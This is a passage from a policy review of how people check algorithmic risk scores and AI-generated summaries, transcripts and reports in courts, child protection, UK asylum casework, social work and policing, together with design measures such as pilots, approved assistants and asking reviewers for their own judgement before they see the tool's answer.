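That meant estimating how people whom the tool would have released but the judge detained would have behaved if freed. Court schedules assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could compare strict judges with lenient ones. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases gave a fairly direct measure of how often such people miss court or get arrested. The researchers used the change in this rate from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what it would be if everyone below that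 score were released.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Most judges overrode more correct recommendations than incorrect ones.

The better judges had similar politics and experience to the others, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also seem to have made better use of facts that the tool did not have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict trouble. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after a case in which a different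 defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These findings depend on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent missed hearings and new crimes. They should do so under that city's law, and the results were similar when the researchers looked at each kind of misconduct separately. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the best judges, so a court could not simply use the estimates to pick the top six, let them override the tool and make everyone else follow it.

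The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. They therefore had few chances to learn information the tool lacked. These conditions are realistic for a busy bail court, but a judge who held a proper hearing might do better.

### When staff and the tool have different aims

Judges in Virginia departed from a risk assessment tool partly because they had goals other than the one it was designed to serve. In the early 2000s, the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage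 points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges still gave alternatives to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended them.

Overall, the tool did not reduce imprisonment, and Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence that it reduced reoffending. A major reason was that the tool gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the tool, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. An audit that treated every departure from the score as an error would count this leniency as thousands of mistakes, though many people would call it good sentencing. In the version published in 2024,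 Stevenson and Doleac add that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but led to longer sentences for young people.

In the courts that used the scores most, racial disparities grew, partly because judges used their discretion to treat high-scoring white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises similar findings from Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

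Kentucky also provides good evidence that a recommendation can influence judges even when it contains no new information. Its bail judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from people at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions in those cases rose by about half.

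Part of that increase came about because the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also became more common for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

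Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the criticism falls on whoever designed it. Judges in Virginia similarly told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing a person who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining a person who would not have. Fear of blame could explain why sex offenders' sentences in Virginia fell overall after the state introduced a separate score for them, even though the score could only support longer sentences. Perhaps judges felt able to be lenient because they could point to a low score if criticized. Neither study measured judges' fear of blame directly, but the idea fits both studies' results.

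The effect could work in the other direction if a tool recommended harsh treatment. Angelova and colleagues found signs of this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024). Just before the vote, bail judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but they went back to normal soon afterwards. The rates of missed hearings and new crimes changed little.

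### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Bail studies can estimate how well judges predict, but they cannot identify particular recommendations that were wrong when the judge saw them. In Allegheny County, a software fault made it possible to identify miscalculated scores that child-protection screeners had seen. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, which changed the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared what the screeners did with both the scores they saw and the scores the tool should have produced.

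Screeners sent 66% of the cases with a mandatory-investigation flag for investigation, including 57% of those whose correct score would not have triggered the flag. They were better at finding danger that the displayed score understated than at recognizing mistaken flags. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second.

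Screeners did not show the same skill with scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they investigated these cases about as often as cases where the same score was correct. This might reflect a sensible fear of leaving a child in danger, but inflated scores could then lead to unnecessary investigations of families.

Unlike many reviewers, the screeners could look up the original records, which still contained the correct information, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment had nothing comparable. New screeners who have always worked with a score might also be worse at spotting a bad one.

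A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score can be a bad guide to a child's safety. Screeners could also have produced this pattern without noticing any errors. Families with understated scores had more worrying histories, so a screener who ignored the score and read the file would also have investigated them more often. However, the investigation rate for cases that qualified for the flag rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, so screeners most likely gave the score some weight but kept reading the file.

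This evidence comes from the tool's first 17 months. In the later interviews, some Allegheny staff said they went along with scores they disagreed with, so the early results may not have lasted.

### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies can easily count how often staff depart from a tool, and the figures vary widely.

| Where | How often people departed from the tool | What else researchers found |
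|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | 24.5% | The judge's decisions differed from the tool's in 30.1% of cases even when the judge could not see it |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | 18% | About 90% of judges did worse than the tool |
| Virginia, alternatives to prison | More than half of those recommended | Judges were lenient with young people despite high scores |
| Allegheny County, mandatory flags | 34% | The rate was 43% where the flag was wrong |

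The Dane County figures show why an agreement rate needs a baseline to measure a tool's influence. The judge made the same decision as the tool in 75.5% of cases with a printout and 69.9% of cases without one. The tool can therefore account for only about six percentage points of the agreement, because the judge and the formula often reached the same answer separately.

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who did better than the tool and judges who did worse overrode it about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the override rate could not distinguish the two groups. In Colorado, the score was almost unrelated to which families the teams investigated. An auditor might have concluded that staff were ignoring the tool, when it was probably helping them.

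Very low override rates raise a different concern, because they could mean either that the tool is excellent or that staff check its results carelessly. Clerks who handled Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people reportedly seldom changed the category the computer had chosen. Police in Spain reportedly seldom change the result of VioGén, which scores the risk that a victim of partner violence will be attacked again. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to take a sample of cases where staff agreed with the tool, examine the full files without seeing its result, and count the errors staff had let through.

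In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the officials who checked flagged applications reportedly did not know why the software had flagged them. An official without that information can look for something suspicious in the file but cannot tell whether the software had a good reason. If the official finds nothing, the flag may have been a mistake or the problem may be well hidden. The override rate in such a system would reflect the officials' caution more than the quality of their review.

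These cases complicate the conclusion of *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI in judging, which found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools. It notes that judges often override the tools, that the Dane County trial found no effect, and that the Virginia tool seemed to lose influence over time. It also cites an earlier analysis of 22 studies that linked risk tools to small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. This is good evidence that risk tools have not taken over sentencing and bail in the United States.

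But people who often override a tool can also rely on it too much. The food-stamp caseworkers rejected a lot of good advice and still followed bad advice. The Kentucky results also show that judges respond strongly to a recommendation when it suits them or protects them from criticism.

There is also little reason to expect benefits clerks to behave like judges, who have legal training, a long tradition of independence and much more freedom to disagree with a tool. The review covers only criminal justice, and most of its evidence is American, so welfare agencies can take little reassurance from it about their own staff.

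## Checking summaries, transcripts and reports written by AI

The trials in courts and child protection tested scores, which a reviewer can take in at a glance. Prose takes longer to check, and even a careful reader can miss what it leaves out.

Suppose an asylum claimant's interview runs to a 50-page transcript, and an AI summary states that police detained her three times. In the transcript she mentions only two detentions, and a caseworker who doubts the number can search for "detained" and settle it in a minute or two. The summary also omits her remark, on page 31, that police came to her brother's house last month to ask where she was. This could decide the claim, because it bears on what would happen to her if she returned. Nothing in the summary shows that the remark is missing, so the caseworker doesn't know what to search for, and the only dependable way to find the omission is to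 read the transcript.

### The argument that review defeats its own purpose

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that police forces want to give to large language models. They say that older police tools, such as risk scores and face matching, each do one technical job with an error rate that developers can measure. The officer adds context that the tool lacks, and can judge whether the result makes sense without redoing the calculation.

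When a language model summarises a case file, it does analysis that the officer would otherwise do. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. Relins and Birks argue that an officer who already knows it didn't need the summary, and one who works it out repeats the work the tool was supposed to save. On this view, a police force can't get both a real check and the full time saving.

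Relins and Birks add that there is no agreed definition of a correct summary. A summary can get every fact right and still mislead through its emphasis. Language models also write fluent, persuasive prose whether or not the content is sound, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may not be what produced it. Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to pause operational use of these models until researchers can test them on particular police tasks, and they want an independent regulator to decide when the evidence is good enough.

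The argument is strong when someone reads the summary instead of the source, but much weaker when the reviewer already knows the source. A social worker who has just spent an hour with a family knows what they said but still has to write it up, so a draft is useful even if they could have written it unaided. Some other tasks are slow to do but quick to check. Finding the right paragraph in a pile of policy documents can take half an hour, while confirming that it answers the question can take a minute. Relins and Birks write about "many" tasks, not all, so they might accept these exceptions, but a general pause would stop them too.

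### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has introduced two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation, which is hard to check, condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search, which should be easier to check, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a claimant's country, and they also have to open the full policy document. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both.

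| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| When | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each round | 30 |
| Cases logged | 334 with the tool, 95 without | 270 with the tool, 214 without |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes on reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision |
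| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Users' confidence | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 79% confident in the answers' accuracy, 5% not confident |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The times are rough because caseworkers logged their own, and the Home Office chose available offices rather than assigning the tools at random. The confidence figures come from only 26 replies, so 23% is six people. Most respondents (77%) thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

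Quality assessors looked at a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion were sound with and without each tool. For the summaries, this result is little evidence of how well human review works, because specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The caseworkers never saw those summaries, so the pilot could not test whether they would have caught the faults.

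In interviews, caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. People are not reliable judges of this, as shown by the Allegheny screener who denied ever changing a recommendation because of a score. The Home Office could have learned more by giving caseworkers some faulty summaries of closed cases and counting how many faults they noticed.

### How much checking would cancel the saving

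The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, so caseworkers must have spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and about 49 minutes with one. Any checking beyond what the pilot's caseworkers already did would reduce this saving. The table below shows the effect for a summary with 20 statements, using assumed times for the first three kinds of check.

| Check | Extra time | Saving left | Would it find an omission? |
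|---|---|---|---|
| Read the summary for anything odd | 2 minutes | 21 minutes | Rarely |
| Search the transcript for each statement, at a minute each | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | Only by chance |
| Follow a link from each statement to the transcript, at 20 seconds each | About 7 minutes | About 16 minutes | Only by chance |
| Read the transcript as thoroughly as before | 23 minutes | None | Probably |

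The full reading cancels the saving. If 9% of summaries are faulty, caseworkers spend more than four hours on these readings for each faulty summary (23 minutes divided by 0.09). That seems justified when a mistake could send somebody back to danger, but an agency that requires the full reading has little reason to buy the tool. The 23 minutes exclude any time the specialists spent on their own checks.

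Norris (2026), the minister responsible at the time, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, replies that the pilot measured minutes spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the case, because some caseworkers used the summary as a refresher, and someone who knows the outline of a story can read the details faster without skipping any. But the pilot could not distinguish faster reading from skimming, which risks missing evidence.

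Linked sources would help with part of the problem. The pilot's summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. With a link beside each statement, a caseworker could quickly see that the claimant had mentioned two detentions, not three. Links also matter to people outside the agency. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for police video, lists what a person needs to contest an AI-generated claim about body-worn camera footage, including the cited stretch of footage, the model version and the error rates.

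However, a link only leads from the summary to the source, so it can't reveal that the summary left out the visit to the brother's house. Links can also make the text seem more trustworthy than the reviewer's knowledge. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI note-taker to four South Korean social workers for two weeks. The workers found and corrected errors when they re-entered the notes, but the tool's citations came to carry more authority than their own observations. Four people are too few to establish how common this is.

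Links to sources work better for policy search than for summaries, because the caseworker needs to find a passage and can then read it in the original. The 37 minutes saved with policy search are therefore easier to reconcile with proper checking than the 23 minutes saved with summaries. The search tool may still miss a second document that contradicts the first. Users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

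### Monitoring after the rollout

The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers policy search in July 2025 and case summaries in April 2026. When an MP asked about error rates shortly before the April launch, Norris gave only the pilot's figures.

Newer figures came from parliamentary questions and information requests, many of them from the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the immigration-law news service EIN, reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45 (22%). They then rechecked 56 that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203.

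Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists may have applied a different standard. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on consistency. The marking form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary does not fail for a low relevance score alone. A summary that omitted the visit to the brother's house could therefore pass. The pass rate doesn't show how many summaries had serious omissions, and the share could be higher than 22% or much lower.

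The Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. The sample size is less of a problem than that percentage suggests, because 203 summaries, if typical, are enough to estimate the overall failure rate to within about six percentage points. But they are too few to show whether the tool does worse for particular groups, since a nationality that made up 5% of cases would contribute about ten summaries. Sampling also does not help claimants whose summaries were not checked.

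Staff could check a larger sample and still save time overall. Thorough checks of 2,000 summaries, at 72 minutes each, would take 2,400 hours, while saving 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases would free almost 27,000 hours. Other public bodies may have less staff time available for checks. Participants in the policing workshops described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) suggested sampling AI reviews of body-camera footage, but some doubted that supervisors would have the resources to do this well.

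One hint of how well caseworkers catch faults by themselves is that they sent seven reports of problems to the Home Office's feedback inbox in four months, according to Illingworth. If 15% of summaries were unfit and the estimate of 70,000 cases is about right, roughly 10,000 unfit summaries reached caseworkers. Most caseworkers either didn't notice the faults or didn't report them. Staff often don't report errors they have already dealt with, so the seven reports are poor evidence of how many faults they noticed.

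Policy search, the easier tool for a caseworker to check, now gets less official testing. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August a new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the specialist testing had stopped.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* goes further and claims there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries. That is an exaggeration, because the specialists' sampling is a form of quality assurance, but the group also points out that nobody has independently audited either tool. It found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. These changes show that saving minutes on a transcript need not lead to more decisions, though staffing, policy or the mix of cases could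 explain them, rather than the tools.

The claimant is often the best person to spot an omission, because they know what the interview covered. Claimants can correct the interview record, but the Home Office neither shows them the summary nor tells them that it used AI. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reported in March 2026 that three barristers consider this probably unlawful, in an opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group. They think fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and give them the summaries. They also think a caseworker who relies on a summary may fail to consider relevant evidence, which could make the decision open to challenge. The opinion has no legal force unless a court agrees.

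An official inspection may come before a ruling. In October 2026 the borders inspector asked the Open Rights Group for more information while planning the next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says trained caseworkers make all the decisions and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

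### Transcription in social work

A social worker who uses AI to write up a visit was there when the family spoke, and so is better placed to check the output than an asylum caseworker. Many British councils have bought tools that record conversations and produce transcripts, summaries or draft assessments. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 councils were using one such product in 2025. The article is about a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and where Parker is an associate director. In 2025, the institute conducted 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used the tools.

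Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in a webinar that CELCIS published as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. People felt more attentive in meetings when they didn't have to take notes, and some neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful.

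The tools also put false and unsuitable material into draft records. In the most serious example, a draft stated that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed the passage and removed it before it reached the council's system. "If I hadn't checked that," the worker said, it could have had implications "further on down the road", according to the British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

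Other drafts contained the wrong names, or remarks about pets and the weather when the worker wanted an account of how parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Parker warns that slight but persistent gender bias could be harder to notice than a false statement. A worker might see nothing wrong with any single record, because the pattern would appear only across many.

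The amount of checking varied widely. Some social workers checked each document line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care law organisation, says some social workers did these quick checks under extreme time pressure.

Social workers can sensibly check a draft from memory or against the recording, depending on what they remember. Suppose a one-hour visit normally takes 40 minutes to write up. Checking a draft from memory might take ten minutes, which saves half an hour. Replaying the whole recording would take an hour, 20 minutes more than writing the notes by hand. The tool is therefore most useful while the social worker remembers the visit well, and it loses much of its advantage if the draft is left until the following week, after a dozen more visits.

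None of the interviewees thought AI errors had got into their own records, but some had seen apparent errors in colleagues' records. The colleagues who missed those errors may all have been outside the study, but it is more likely that some interviewees had missed errors too, since people don't know about the errors they miss. The study can't show how often this happens. Councils mostly measure time saved, and few have the staff to compare finished records with what people said.

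People who read the record later don't have the social worker's memory of the conversation. A supervisor may rely on the record to decide whether a child is in danger, and a court may use it as evidence. Relins and Birks make a similar point about police summaries, which can look like routine administration but may later be used to make a serious decision. Some councils have banned transcription tools for statutory work, while others allow them if the social worker reviews the text. Some police forces don't permit the tools in joint meetings, so a social worker may have to follow different rules from one meeting to the next.

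Almost everywhere, social workers are responsible for the accuracy of AI-written records. The institute found that workers accepted this as part of their professional duty, although many had little training in the risks and no standard for how thorough a check should be. Bruff asks whether they should also be held responsible for errors that originate with the companies that build the models. A worker who skims a record is partly to blame for any errors in it, but so is a council that assumes two-minute checks when it calculates its savings. Parker argues that councils should set aside some of the time saved for review.

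Dumfries and Galloway Council, in Scotland, has tried something similar. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work service, told the webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average, and that the council would not use the time to give them more cases. Staff must edit every note. Line managers also check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This check could improve the writing, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting can't tell whether the content is true. Removing signs of AI could even make errors harder to trace, because reviewers in Victoria detected unapproved ChatGPT use from odd wording. The institute would rather make AI-generated records easier to identify.

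The public seems to care a good deal about whether a person checks what the AI writes. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about a social-care assessment. When the description mentioned an AI note-taker but no human check, they rated the process much worse on almost every measure. When it included a check, they rated the process about as well as one with handwritten notes, though better on transparency and worse on privacy. But the carers read only a short description, which didn't tell them whether the social worker had spent two minutes on the check or an hour.

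### A football match that never took place

Nobody at West Midlands Police caught an AI error that would have taken a minute to check. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025, and a local safety committee had advised the club to sell no tickets to the Israeli team's supporters. On 24 October the police gave the committee a report to support that advice. It described a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but no such match had taken place.

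The chief inspector of constabulary set out preliminary findings in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The chief constable of West Midlands Police had told inspectors and MPs that the force didn't use AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told inspectors that the false match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable later admitted in a letter to MPs that the false match came from Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

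An officer could have looked up West Ham's results without repeating any analysis, so Relins and Birks's dilemma doesn't explain this failure. The commander who wrote the report had approval from the force's most senior level, but some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. If senior officers didn't know that Copilot had supplied a fact, they also had less reason to look it up.

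The false match cannot have been the committee's reason for the ban on supporters, because the committee had already given its advice on 16 October, after a police briefing that did not contain the error. It may have influenced the commanders, since Cooke thought they would have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation. Many accounts attribute the ban to the false match, including Computing's headline and a summary, labelled as AI-generated, in the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026).

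Most of the errors Cooke listed had no reported connection with AI. The police wrote that the Netherlands had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. The report also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke attributed the one-sided picture partly to confirmation bias.

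Some of the disputed claims concerned what Dutch commanders had told a West Midlands officer in an online meeting on 1 October. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so the inspectors could not establish what the Dutch police had said. An AI transcript might have contained mistakes, but the inspectors could have checked it against a recording.

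## Design measures for better tools, better review and fewer workarounds

A poor tool is easiest to fix before an agency buys it. Once staff depend on it, the agency needs reviewers to catch its errors and managers to notice when they stop using it as intended.

### Studying the work before buying

To find out what staff need, a researcher can sit with them and note what they are trying to decide, what information they look for and where they get stuck. The agency can then build a rough version of a tool and let frontline workers try it, first on past cases and then on a few new ones. The agency should set the pass mark before the first test, so that nobody lowers it later out of enthusiasm for the project.

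England's Department for Education followed most of this procedure in a three-month experiment. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), an account by the digital agency that worked on it, starts with the problem. A central team wrote guidance on delivering policy and spent a lot of time answering questions from regional officers. Some of the answers were already in the guidance, but there was so much of it that ordinary search didn't find them. The work then went in four steps:

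1. In two weeks of research, the project team listed several ways an assistant might help and chose the ones that promised the most benefit for the least effort.
2. It built a prototype with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for making chatbots, and put it in Teams, where the officers already spent much of their day.
3. Officers tried the prototype on past questions and commented on its answers in sessions with a researcher.
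4. The team improved the prototype, and officers used it on new questions for a fortnight and kept a diary.

The assistant was good at finding the relevant passage of national guidance for an expert who already knew the local situation. It could not answer questions that depended on local knowledge, and in some subjects it interpreted the guidance too poorly to be much help. Its authoritative tone suited the experts but not the generalists who had asked the questions, so the team used different tones for different parts of an answer in later versions. dxw recommended a wider rollout only for the uses that had worked.

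The account has no figures for accuracy or time saved, and it comes from a supplier that could win further work. The team could easily have strengthened the third step by counting how many past questions the assistant got right, since those questions already have answers. Even so, the experiment showed which questions the tool suited, which a satisfaction survey might well not have shown.

Testing a tool with users late in development costs more than testing it early. *Gap in user understanding*, a scenario in Australian government guidance, describes a hypothetical agency that builds a chatbot without consulting frontline staff or citizens. In the pilot, the chatbot fails to recognise diverse accents and gives vague answers when people ask why they must supply a document. The guidance reasonably counts it as a success that the pilot exposed these faults before launch, but by then the agency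 has paid for most of the development.

French government inspectors also advise starting from the work that staff really do (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*). Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing agencies that did this research with agencies that skipped it. The case for the research rests on examples like these and on its low cost compared with that of a failed system.

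### Being free to stop

Organisations often stop AI projects. Cunéo and colleagues cite estimates that 70% to 95% of AI trials never lead to a working service, though they add that trials are cheap to start and organisations aren't selective about them. Stopping a project is harder after years of work and publicity.

Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that picked out applications for social assistance that might need investigation. According to overheid.nl, the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The city waited until the end of the pilot to decide whether to continue. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that Amsterdam had taken most of the usual precautions. The city corrected ethnic bias that appeared in early tests, chose an explainable algorithm and consulted a council of welfare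 recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

In Amsterdam's live pilot, the algorithm was still biased and was no more effective than caseworkers. The biases included one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's page on the investigation. The corrections made after early testing had not been enough, which is a good reason to follow tests on past cases with a small live pilot. The pilot also let Amsterdam compare the tool with caseworkers working without it, which gives an agency much more evidence than measuring only whether staff like a tool.

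A tool can also do well in a trial and still not be worth keeping. Caddy was a chatbot that the British government developed with Citizens Advice, a charity whose advisers help people with problems such as debt and benefits. A supervisor checked each answer before the adviser saw it. In a randomised trial, supervisors passed 80% of answers without changes, and advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's issue, according to DSIT's *Caddy*, a page from the science and technology department. (The 80% is a rate of approval, so it counts any error the supervisor missed as a good answer.)

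The department closed Caddy and three other in-house tools in 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the minister said commercial products had overtaken several of the four. This is a sensible reason to close a tool if staff can use the replacement, but if they can't, some will probably find their own tools.

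Britain's benefits department dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, according to The Independent. They included Aigent, which summarised evidence for disability payments and which the department had recently promoted as an example of AI's potential. Agencies can make such decisions easier by naming who can stop a project, what result would stop it and when the decision will be made. The date should not be too early. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) records that British teams found it difficult to show value at the start of a project. Cunéo and colleagues recommend standard contract clauses that would let an agency halt a system or change supplier.

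### Bans, permissions and approved assistants

An agency that wants less unapproved AI use can forbid outside products, permit them for harmless material, or provide its own.

| Measure | How it works | What it costs | Evidence that it reduces unapproved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The agency blocks AI websites and forbids their use | Staff lose useful tools, and some may switch to personal phones | No before-and-after count found; network logs miss phones |
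| Permission for non-sensitive material | Staff may enter information that is already public | Training, and a judgement by each worker about what is sensitive | None found; some use stops being unapproved because the rule has changed |
| Approved assistant | The agency provides a secure general-purpose chatbot | Licences, computing power, security and support | Users in one French trial reported using outside tools less |

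The US government has put a lot of effort into approved assistants. The State Department has an internal chatbot called StateChat, and the General Services Administration runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try models from several companies. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, is much larger. It began with Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that ChatGPT and Grok have since been added.

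A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. About 80,000 were using generative AI when the administration took office, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A headline published a day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), gives a higher figure for a single week than Harper gives for all users to date. The two figures must measure different things or come from different dates.

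Either way, take-up was very fast, but this doesn't show what happened to unapproved use. Some of the new users may have given up personal accounts, others may have kept them, and many may never have used AI at work before. There appears to be no published measurement of unapproved use before and after the launch of StateChat, USAi or GenAI.mil. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, set out to measure efficiency, job satisfaction and quality in its Copilot trial, but not whether staff stopped using other products.

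The closest thing to such a measurement comes from France, where the government gave 10,000 officials an in-house assistant between December 2025 and June 2026. In *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by the government's reform directorate (DITP), 56% of testers in the finance and justice ministries said they used tools such as ChatGPT less often at work because of the assistant. Yet 57% thought other AI products met their needs better. An approved tool may therefore draw staff away from other tools without being the best available, perhaps because staff value having permission.

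This evidence is still weak. DITP asked people to remember a change instead of counting their visits to outside chatbots, and its question presented the assistant as the cause of the reduction. Senior grades made up 86% of the sample. In the finance ministries, 1,359 people answered the first questionnaire but only 465 answered the last. Those who lost interest may have gone back to ChatGPT.

Cunéo and colleagues want every French public official to have a secure general-purpose AI tool, partly because of unapproved use, which they write could involve up to 40% of officials. That figure is for local authority staff and comes from a survey by an association of senior local government managers, so it may not hold for ministries or hospitals.

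An agency could better test whether its assistant reduces the use of outside chatbots by introducing it in some offices a few months before others and comparing the two groups, with an anonymous survey to cover use on personal phones. Without such a test, the most sensible policy seems to be to provide an approved assistant and let staff use public tools for public material. A ban makes more sense for a few tasks, such as writing evidence for a court, than for a whole agency.

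Approved assistants can be expensive to run at this scale. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the department did not have enough computing capacity. An approved tool protects the data but does not make the text accurate. The Victorian child-protection worker could have produced the same misleading passage about the doll with a secure chatbot.

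### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Reviewers who see a tool's answer first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An agency can try to prevent this by requiring reviewers to record their own decision before they see the tool's answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this measure and two others on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

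| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra effort more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong but hardly changed overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people who had to make this effort were slightly less accurate, at about 67% compared with 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that such measures make people rely less on correct advice.

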